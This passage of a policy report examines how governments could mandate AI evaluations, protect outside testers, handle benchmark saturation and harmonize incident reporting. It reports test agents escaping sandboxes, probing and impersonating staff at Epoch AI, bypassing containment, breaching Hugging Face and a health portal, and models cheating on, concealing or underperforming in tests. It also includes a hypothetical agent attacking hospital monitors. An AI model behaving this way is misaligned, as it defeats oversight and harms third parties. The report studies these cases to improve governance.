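Evaluators still disagree about how much to publish. Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold dangerous data and techniques for defeating safeguards. NIST suggests sharing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest secret. A law could settle much of this by giving the public the test settings and margins of error, and giving the authority the complete logs.

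A mandated template could require a few fields in every report, such as the harness, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating, with a separate annex for each type of test. Researchers have already drafted detailed reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests, and a third party can also use these criteria to grade a developer's report.

### Access and time for outside testers

METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that OpenAI provided the final model, a version called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI reviewed METR's post under an informal understanding that it would check for confidential material and not try to change the conclusions. METR says the review did not change the post's conclusions or tone.

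A law could turn that understanding into a legal right. The developer would have a fixed number of days to remove trade secrets, but it couldn't block a finding about risk. METR thinks it's reasonable for developers to check for secrets, so the law would protect what both sides already accept. It would also cover testers whose reputations give them less bargaining power.

The EU's Code recommends at least 20 business days for testing. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). That is more than 200 transcripts a day, so they relied heavily on AI to read them. They concentrated on one week in July, although OpenAI had seen signs of agents leaving their test environments as early as May.

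Companies and evaluators disagree more about how deep evaluators' access should be. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) argues that the right mix of outside assessments depends on the risks of concern, how people will use the model, the company's own expertise and how close the model is to a capability threshold. Closer scrutiny of more dangerous models makes sense, but if the developer's own tests establish how close a model is to the threshold, a weak test would also lead to lighter scrutiny. A legal minimum level of scrutiny for every frontier model would limit how much developers could gain from weak tests.

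METR found Sol's cheating and concealment partly reassuring, because they were easy to see and OpenAI reported them. If a later model shows much less bad behaviour, it may have improved, or training may have taught it to avoid detection. METR argues that a conventional test before release cannot show which has happened, and this is another reason it wants deep access.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, might be able to fix how dangerous capabilities are tested. The commentator Zvi writes in his weekly review, *AI #197*, that OpenAI now allows at least some form of them. A voluntary arrangement lets the company choose which evaluators it admits and what they see.

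### Rules for the testers

A law that gives testers more powerful access should also set conditions for how they use it. In October 2026, agents that Trajectory Labs was testing probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three such events. The agents also impersonated Epoch AI staff but did not reach any private data.

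Trajectory wanted to know whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, Trajectory told them to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began looking for passwords and test logs. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for them to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, and the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy it had planted. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this.

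Trajectory discovered the events by rereading transcripts and warned Epoch the next morning. The two organizations then moved the test to a copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's address and got around the redirection meant to contain them. They also exchanged attack methods through a shared store of software packages. Trajectory admitted failings in its procedures, including running experiments without consent.

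The events suggest that a mandate could require evaluators to get permission before a test names a real organization, watch the agents while the test runs, and stop the test and warn the target as soon as an agent gets out. Isolation has to cover shared services such as the package store as well as the open internet.

Fictional targets also need checking. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test whose fictional company had the same name as a real internet domain, even though the testing firm normally checks for such overlaps.

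Strict isolation, however, can reveal the test to the model. Agents that noticed they were on a copy learned that they were probably being tested, and a model may behave differently once it knows that. From 26 October, Epoch agreed to further tests with internet access, so those tests were realistic and had the target's consent. Few targets would agree to that, so evaluators will often have to choose between a realistic test and a well-contained one.

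### Writing a specification for one test

A shared core would be a small set of tests that every developer runs the same way, alongside any others it chooses. The institutes want consistent scoring, but they haven't agreed on a set of dangerous-capability tests.

Sol's disputed time horizon shows what a specification would have to contain. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It cheats in four attempts, and in the other six it succeeds three times and fails three times.

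- If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, or 30%.
- If evaluators discard the cheating, it succeeds in 3 of 6, or 50%.
- If cheating counts as success, it succeeds in 7 of 10, or 70%.

If other long tasks gave similar results, the model's time horizon would be below, about or above 16 hours, depending on that choice. The next table specifies it and the other choices that affect the figure. The number of attempts and the budget rule are illustrative.

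| Setting | Rule | Choice it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Release version with safeguards off | Testing a weaker or more guarded copy |
| Tasks | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set, complete | Leaving out inconvenient tasks |
| Harness | METR's standard agent harness, in a named version | Choosing the harness with the preferred score |
| Attempts | Six per task, all counted | Reporting the best or worst attempt |
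| Budget | Maximum reasoning effort and one token limit for all; running out counts as failure | Stopping a model early |
| Cheating | Two reviewers check each suspected case; confirmed cheating counts as failure | Switching between the three treatments |
| Human baseline | Measured times where they exist, otherwise marked estimates | Changing a task's length after seeing results |
| Result | Time horizon with its 95% interval and the share of attempts with cheating | Publishing a single number without its uncertainty |

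Under this treatment of cheating, METR's data for Sol give an estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. A regulator could require every developer to report the estimate calculated this way, so that none could advertise 270 hours or claim 5 hours instead.

The figure would still be uncertain, and the interval captures only part of that uncertainty. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so there is little evidence about where Sol's success rate falls. The human times are also unreliable, because METR (2026) had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If people needed half the estimated time, Sol's horizon would be about 5.7 hours.

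The specification also doesn't establish what Sol could have done without cheating. Evaluators could get better evidence by closing each loophole and rerunning the task. But every fix changes the test, so they would have to rerun earlier models on the new version to keep the results comparable. Reviewers will also miss some cheating.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wants developers, researchers and governments to address why models cheat on tests. Axios reports that she called for new science and minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat. That would require changing how models are trained, which no scoring rule can do.

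### How quickly tests go out of date

The strongest argument against writing a test into law is that the test may become obsolete in less time than the law took to pass. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. About 14 months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

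Those two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. The first used 50 problems. The second used the 43 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a corrected set published after Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A law that prescribed the original set would have made developers report scores on faulty questions until someone amended the law.

OpenAI found similar flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that developers had used for years to compare models. In February 2026 it audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had test cases that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI picked the problems most likely to be faulty, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set. But the audit still found about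 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, which is enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model could therefore pass a faulty test by reproducing an answer from its training data, while a model that wrote its own correct solution could fail.

A low score on a hard test of cyber-attacks is some evidence that a model is not very dangerous. Once the test is saturated, meaning that models solve nearly all of it, it can no longer provide that evidence, but it doesn't show that they could attack a real bank either. A rule could set a threshold in advance, for example 80%, above which a test no longer counts as evidence of low risk and the developer must use a harder one.

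### Models that recognize tests

New questions don't help if a model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests models for deception, argues that a model capable of deceiving could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently after release. Evaluators check whether a model has detected a test mainly by reading its reasoning, which sometimes mentions that it seems to be in one. More capable models may become better at hiding this.

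This is already a practical concern. METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. According to AI Evaluation Digest, the *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence that some models have begun to underperform during safety tests. The agents that recognized the copy of Epoch's website are another case, though they responded by looking for the real one.

A mandate could require developers to give testers the model's raw reasoning and to report how often that reasoning mentions being tested. NAAIMES already advises evaluators to report such remarks with their results, and warns that a model may recognize a test without saying so. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that the model did not recognize the test. If a law set a maximum, it might also encourage developers to train models to stop making such remarks without stopping them from recognizing tests.

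### Versions, secret questions and open methods

Governments can answer part of this criticism by putting the test in a document that officials can update. NAAIMES recommends numbering versions so that users can tell a major redesign from a small addition or a bug fix. The law would require "the version in force on the release date", and a technical body would publish new versions. That body could compare the old and new versions by running both on the same few models. Developers would have to adapt to each new version, and those that expected to do badly would lobby the technical body instead of the legislature.

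Keeping test questions secret addresses the risk that models will memorize them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons, an industry consortium, administers its AILuminate safety benchmark privately and keeps reserve prompts so that it can rotate them. A harder problem is that a developer running its own model can normally see every question a tester sends. Working with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Google and its partners tried a method that hides the prompts from Google. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that this method will matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

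The evidence for such methods is still preliminary. The collaboration published how its method works but no score for the model. An earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the UK's institute used GPT-2, an old and very small model, and five rows of a public dataset in place of a confidential biosecurity test. The secure computation took just over a minute. A modern agent test can involve thousands of steps and outside tools, so governments should see a full trial before they make developers rely on these methods.

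Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders helped expose faults in SWE-bench because they could see its tasks and logs. A government that withholds its questions needs independent reviewers who can read them, and it should publish each set after retiring it. Epoch has begun a series of reviews that rate the quality of AI benchmarks (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and it has marked SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". A regulator could require such a review before a benchmark gains legal force, and every year after that.

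The simplest response is to mandate what developers report but not how they test. Developers could then adopt a better test as soon as it is available, and readers would know how they had used it. But disclosure alone didn't make the hypothetical firms' scores of 20% and 89% comparable. A small set of shared tests with replaceable questions would make scores comparable for a few abilities, and developers could choose the rest of their tests.

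### Common thresholds for action

Governments that agreed on tests would still have to decide what result should trigger action. None of the network's eight points of consensus sets a threshold. Members haven't even settled whether an evaluation needs a risk model, and without one it is hard to explain why an AI model that scores 51% should be restricted when one that scores 49% is legal.

The choice of rule matters because test results are uncertain. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, and Sol's result was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.

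| What must exceed 24 hours | Result for Sol | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| The lower end of the interval | No safeguards | Thin testing lowers this end, so it pays |
| The central estimate | No safeguards | Precision doesn't matter |
| The upper end of the interval | Safeguards | More testing can lower this end, so it pays |

Roughly four times as much data of the same kind would narrow the interval to about 7.5 to 21 hours, half its current width on a logarithmic scale. If the central estimate stayed the same, the safeguards would no longer apply to Sol. Using the upper end of the interval therefore gives a developer a reason to test thoroughly, but it also restricts some safe models and favours companies that can afford more tests.

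Even a precise score might be the wrong basis for a decision. METR's own measurement of Sol was unreliable, so it relied on other evidence to judge the model. A law with one numerical threshold would have prevented officials from considering such evidence.

A threshold could trigger further testing instead of a restriction. France's institute recommends deciding first who will use a result and which findings would change what they do next, then starting with light tests and testing more deeply where these show a signal. If a law worked this way, outside testers would spend several weeks testing any model that scored high on the shared core, and officials would decide about safeguards afterwards. An error at the first stage would only delay a developer, so governments could set that threshold low without having to agree on exactly when a model becomes too dangerous.

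### Auditing the developer's own evidence

Governments could also let developers run the tests and have outsiders check the evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. Their 28 affiliations include universities, METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Some of these could win business from an audit requirement, as could AVERI, the organization that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but lawmakers should get advice on its cost from people with no stake in it.

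An audit of this kind starts with the developer's claim. If Birch, the other invented firm, says its model can't carry out a serious cyber-attack, the auditor would ask whether the tasks were hard enough, read failed transcripts and repeat some runs. Illinois's compliance audit could be limited to checking whether Birch ran the tests it promised. The broader audit can keep up with new methods and cover things that test scores don't measure, such as who has access to the model's weights.

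Two clean audits don't show which company's model is more dangerous. Auditors also have to judge how much effort is enough, so their standards may diverge. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, argues for taking measurement away from AI companies and claims that every other high-stakes industry has done this. That is an exaggeration, since large banks still calculate many of their own risk weights and carmakers have played a large part in their own emissions tests.

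California's approach also depends on outside checks, and Singer and colleagues conclude that the state will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. If a law required audits before there were enough qualified auditors, companies might get quick approvals from whoever was available.

Audits would work better with a small common test. Bank supervisors exposed differences between banks' models by having them all assess the same portfolio, and auditors could run one secret set of tasks on every frontier model. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both report 20% on their own cyber-attack tests, but on the auditors' tasks Alder's model scores 22% and Birch's scores 60%. The auditors would then have reason to read Birch's transcripts first, though the gap wouldn't prove that Birch had tested badly, since its own tasks might be harder.

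## What happens when several governments mandate different protocols?

A developer subject to several governments' protocols usually has to follow all of them. The rules seldom contradict one another, so it can comply by filing more reports, each on its own deadline. Governments could reduce this work by agreeing on one rule, but each would rather the others changed theirs. They are in the same game of conflicting preferences that Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers, play over test methods.

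Regulators have less reason than developers to agree on a common protocol. If New York switched to California's form, developers would save staff time, while New York would have to change its rules and retrain its officials. A common form would benefit regulators by letting them pool evidence, since each now sees only the incidents reported to it.

### One incident, seven filings

Suppose Alder has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has users in the EU, California and New York. On Monday 1 March 2027 it discovers that one of its agents has escaped its control, broken into a hospital's network and shut down the patient monitors. One patient is injured and others are in danger until the evening. Alder fixes the underlying fault on 10 May.

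| Due by | Recipient | Rule | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Police or another suitable authority | California and New York, 24 hours for imminent danger | Urgent notice |
| 3 March | European AI Office | EU Code, two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | First report |
| 4 March | New York's new AI office | RAISE Act, 72 hours | Incident report |
| 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53, 15 days | Incident report |
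| 31 March and 28 April | European AI Office | EU Code, every four weeks | Two interim reports |
| 9 July | European AI Office | EU Code, 60 days after the fix | Final report |

The total is seven filings to four recipients, if one urgent notice serves both New York and California. CSIS lists the same 24-hour rule for both states.

Alder could put all the facts in one report, finish the first version by 3 March and send it to all three regulators. The two states ask for much less detail than the EU, so the European version would need only a few extra lines on why the event meets the states' definition. But none of the three regulators has to accept a report filed with another, so Alder would still have to submit it three times. Its lawyers might also object to giving the states a root-cause analysis that state law doesn't require and that a state attorney general could use against the company.

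A shared document also wouldn't settle which events to report. If nobody had been hurt or put in danger, Alder would probably have had to report only to the EU.

The example assumes that every reporting period starts when Alder discovers the incident, which can be long after it happens. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October. If governments agreed on "72 hours" but not on whether to count from the incident or its discovery, their deadlines could still be months apart.

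### The precedent of cyber-incident reports

American companies already face this problem when they report cyber-attacks. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that 22 federal agencies administered 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, and that agencies had proposed seven more. Banks had 36 hours to notify their regulator of a serious incident, pipeline operators had 24 hours, and listed companies had four business days after deciding that an incident mattered to investors.

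Some of these differences had good reasons. The securities regulator wants investors to read the report, whereas the cybersecurity agency, CISA, collects reports in confidence so it can help victims and warn others. The department recommended a model definition, a model deadline, a common form and possibly a single portal, but it could not impose them on independent regulators.

Progress since then has been slow. A 2022 law required CISA to write a single rule for critical infrastructure, under which companies must report incidents within 72 hours. CISA proposed the rule in 2024, missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. A company that reports similar information to another agency can skip the report to CISA only if the two agencies have signed an agreement. A Senate bill that would have put a committee in charge of harmonizing cybersecurity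 rules expired at the end of 2024.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, proposed a common format for incident reports in April 2023 and published the final version, called FIRE, in April 2025. FIRE defines the fields for initial, interim and final reports and is available in machine-readable form. Each authority still sets its own reporting triggers and deadlines, and can adopt all, part or none of the format.

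Dozens of countries finished FIRE, a shared format, in two years, while one country needed at least four years for a single binding rule. This comparison makes FIRE look better than it is, because no country had to give anything up to agree on a voluntary format, and banks will save little work unless their own regulators adopt it.

### Five routes to one protocol

| Route | What it makes common | Main weakness | Position in December 2026 |
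|---|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state law | Potentially everything, in one country | A weak federal rule could replace stronger state ones | Congress has not passed it |
| Copying between states | Definitions and wording | Mistakes spread, and details drift | New York has copied California's definition but not its deadline |
| Recognition of another government's report | The filing itself | Each government must trust the other's rule | California can recognize federal rules only |
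| International standards | Terms and fields | Slow, and without force until a law cites them | A standard for incident data is planned |
| Shared format with local triggers | Fields | Each authority still hears of different events | The OECD has published a form, which is voluntary |

Copying has done the most so far to make governments' rules similar, as New York's law shows. CSIS attributes the wider similarity between American and European rules to state legislators coordinating their bills and to many of the same researchers, campaigners and companies advising lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic.

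But copying also spreads flaws. California's definition did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and New York adopted the same definition before anyone had seen it fail. Both states now have to amend their laws to close the gap, and they may do it differently.

Recognition would save Alder the most work with the least legislation. California's clause on equivalent federal rules could serve as a model, but it doesn't cover reports filed in New York or Brussels. A government is unlikely to recognize a report that omits information the government needs, so recognition is easier once the reports' fields match.

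Standards bodies could supply those fields, as *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) recommends, but they are often late. European bodies missed their 2025 deadline for standards under the AI Act, which was a main reason the EU postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems.

The most realistic first step for incident reports is a shared format, with each government still deciding which incidents must be reported and how soon. California would not have to accept Europe's definition of a serious incident, and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Alder would keep one record of the hospital incident, update it as it learned more, and send each authority the fields its law requires.

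A shared format helps much less with evaluations than with incident reports, because it doesn't make scores from different tests comparable. If two governments required different tests, a developer could run both at a higher cost, and each government could then compare developers by their scores on its own test.

### Would Congress override the states?

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws without passing a statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase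 State AI Laws* (2026). A lasting override would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

Three federal proposals would change what developers report or who tests their models.

| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Senator Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Referred to House committees in July 2026; a sponsor is rewriting it | Referred to a House committee in June 2026 | An outline from October 2026, not a bill |
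| Deadline for incidents | 72 hours | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent | None announced |
| Main reportable events | Stolen weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception | Evasion of human control, stolen weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | Dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards, loss of control over agents |
| Outside testing | Private organizations that the government licenses | None | Government and independent experts |

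The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a single national protocol. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would let a new under secretary in the Commerce Department prescribe the format of incident reports and let state attorneys general opt in to receive them. One filing could then reach the federal government and every state that opted in. The bill's 72-hour deadline replaced a 15-day deadline in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post.

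The bill also defines an incident more broadly than California does. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified if one of the models involved was above the bill's computing threshold.

The bill would not create a common test, so two licensed organizations could test two developers in different ways. Each organization applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would judge whether they were adequate and set minimum requirements. The under secretary could also revoke a licence if new technology made the holder's methods obsolete, which handles outdated tests better than writing a specific test into the statute.

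The July text would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, outside audits and risk transparency. Trahan's office said the bill would also federalize the existing frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). AVERI, the auditing institute, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. Developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, so overriding state laws immediately could leave a long gap.

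On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a different approach, "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would keep the federal law from weakening state protections, but the rules would be less uniform. Somebody would also have to decide what "more protective" means. For example, a state law that covered every near miss but allowed 15 days to report would be stronger than the federal rule on coverage but weaker on speed.

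Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has no clause overriding the states' reporting duties, so by itself it would add an eighth filing to Alder's seven. The bill has two unusual features. First, developers would have to report some dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, so evaluation results would go through the same channel as incident reports. Second, near misses would count only if something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. OpenAI might therefore have had to report its agents' attempt if Hugging Face's defences had stopped them, but not if OpenAI's own monitoring had caught them first.

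Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would bar courts and regulators from using a report against the company that filed it, although they could act on facts they established independently. The penalty would be up to $2 million per violation, with each day counted separately. A report 30 days late could thus cost a company $60 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

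A plan from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give the government a larger part in testing. NIST would write safety standards, and government and independent experts would test models continuously, MeriTalk reported. Auditors would have to verify that a developer met federal safeguards before it could release a covered model.

None of the three is close to becoming law, and bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Trahan may therefore go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes, and Cantwell could return as committee chair.

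Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard and could veto a bill that lets states keep stronger laws. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need dozens of Republicans to join them.

### Who should write the rule?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind want common rules that leave much of the technical content to developers. When Anthropic proposed a transparency law in July 2025, it argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The law, whichever level of government passed it, would make the largest developers publish their safety practices. Google DeepMind says in its safety framework that its precautions protect society only if other developers take similar ones. Its parent company, Google, asked the US federal government in 2025 to override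 state laws on frontier models and to work with industry on standards.

The companies know their models best and can revise a test faster than a legislature can, but they also have a stake in the result. Ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, wrote in September that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code, objects to companies evaluating themselves.

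Government testers have an advantage in comparing models. CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, has agreements to examine models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, so it could run the same test on all of them. It can also use classified knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks.

However, the agreements are voluntary. A House bill would have CAISI test every model it evaluates for the ability to do AI research on its own, and would let CAISI request developers' internal figures on how much of that research nobody reviews. Developers could still decline to take part, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

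Critics of common rules worry that they favour large companies. If an annual audit cost every developer $5 million, it would take 30% of revenue from a company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's revenue test for a "large" developer (about $17 million a year), but 0.3% from one at the "very large" threshold (about $1.7 billion). However, the smaller company would be covered only if it also spent at least $333 million a year on AI development, and the audit would add only 1.5% to that. The sponsors rely on this point to argue that the bill spares start-ups.

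Large companies may gain more from shaping the rules than from their ability to pay for audits. CSIS found that largely the same handful of developers advised on all the frameworks it compared, and that the American laws that passed mirrored existing industry practice. A rule based on these developers' methods would suit them better than it would suit a newcomer with a different kind of model.

Different rules in every state can hurt small companies too. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued at a December panel that they bear the heaviest costs of inconsistent laws and may withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but few of them concern frontier models. Its estimate that federal override would save the government $600 billion by 2035 depends on its own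 assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

Supporters of state experiments argue that nobody yet knows which rules work. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He also objects to freezing state law for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". His bill, which set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, failed in February after the White House called it "unfixable".

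For frontier developers, though, the results of state experiments are hard to interpret. The same few companies report to every state, so a company that has to send New York a report within 72 hours will probably send California the same document. Officials would then learn little about whether California's longer deadline produces better reports. Experiments with audits are more promising, because Illinois will require audits from 2028 and California and New York do not. States could learn more from either kind of experiment if they used the same form.

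### When should one government warn another?

None of the American state laws tells officials when to alert a foreign government. In June, OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal, so the developer was in one country and the victim in another. Gomez and colleagues looked for operational criteria for such cases and found none.

The OECD is the natural place to agree on vocabulary, and other researchers already use its definition to compare countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applied it to countries outside the United States and China and found that ten of the 20 had no duty of their own to report serious incidents. France and Germany are among the ten because their duties come from EU law. The other eight could adopt the OECD's form without replacing anything. But the OECD can't compel its members to report,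 and a form doesn't give officials an emergency contact.

Public health offers a model for that decision. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event if at least two of four criteria are met: the event's impact is serious, it is unusual, it may spread across borders, or it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Officials don't have to wait for a death toll or prove the cause before notifying.

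An AI version could include four questions: is the harm serious, is the model's behaviour new, are people or systems in another country exposed, and does containing the incident require another government's help? The answer to the second and third questions would probably have been yes for the Australian breach, even if it did little damage. The same might be true of many smaller escapes, and a government that received an alert about each one would soon stop reading them carefully. Governments could send urgent alerts only for incidents that cause serious harm or require another government's help to contain, and report the rest in a monthly summary.

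Urgent alerts also need a channel between rival governments. Cantwell proposes a secure line to China, modelled on the Cold War "red phone", for incidents that threaten either country. Representative Sam Liccardo plans a bill to let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures and testing protocols. A hotline could work without common tests, but officials in both countries would need to share a definition of "loss of control".
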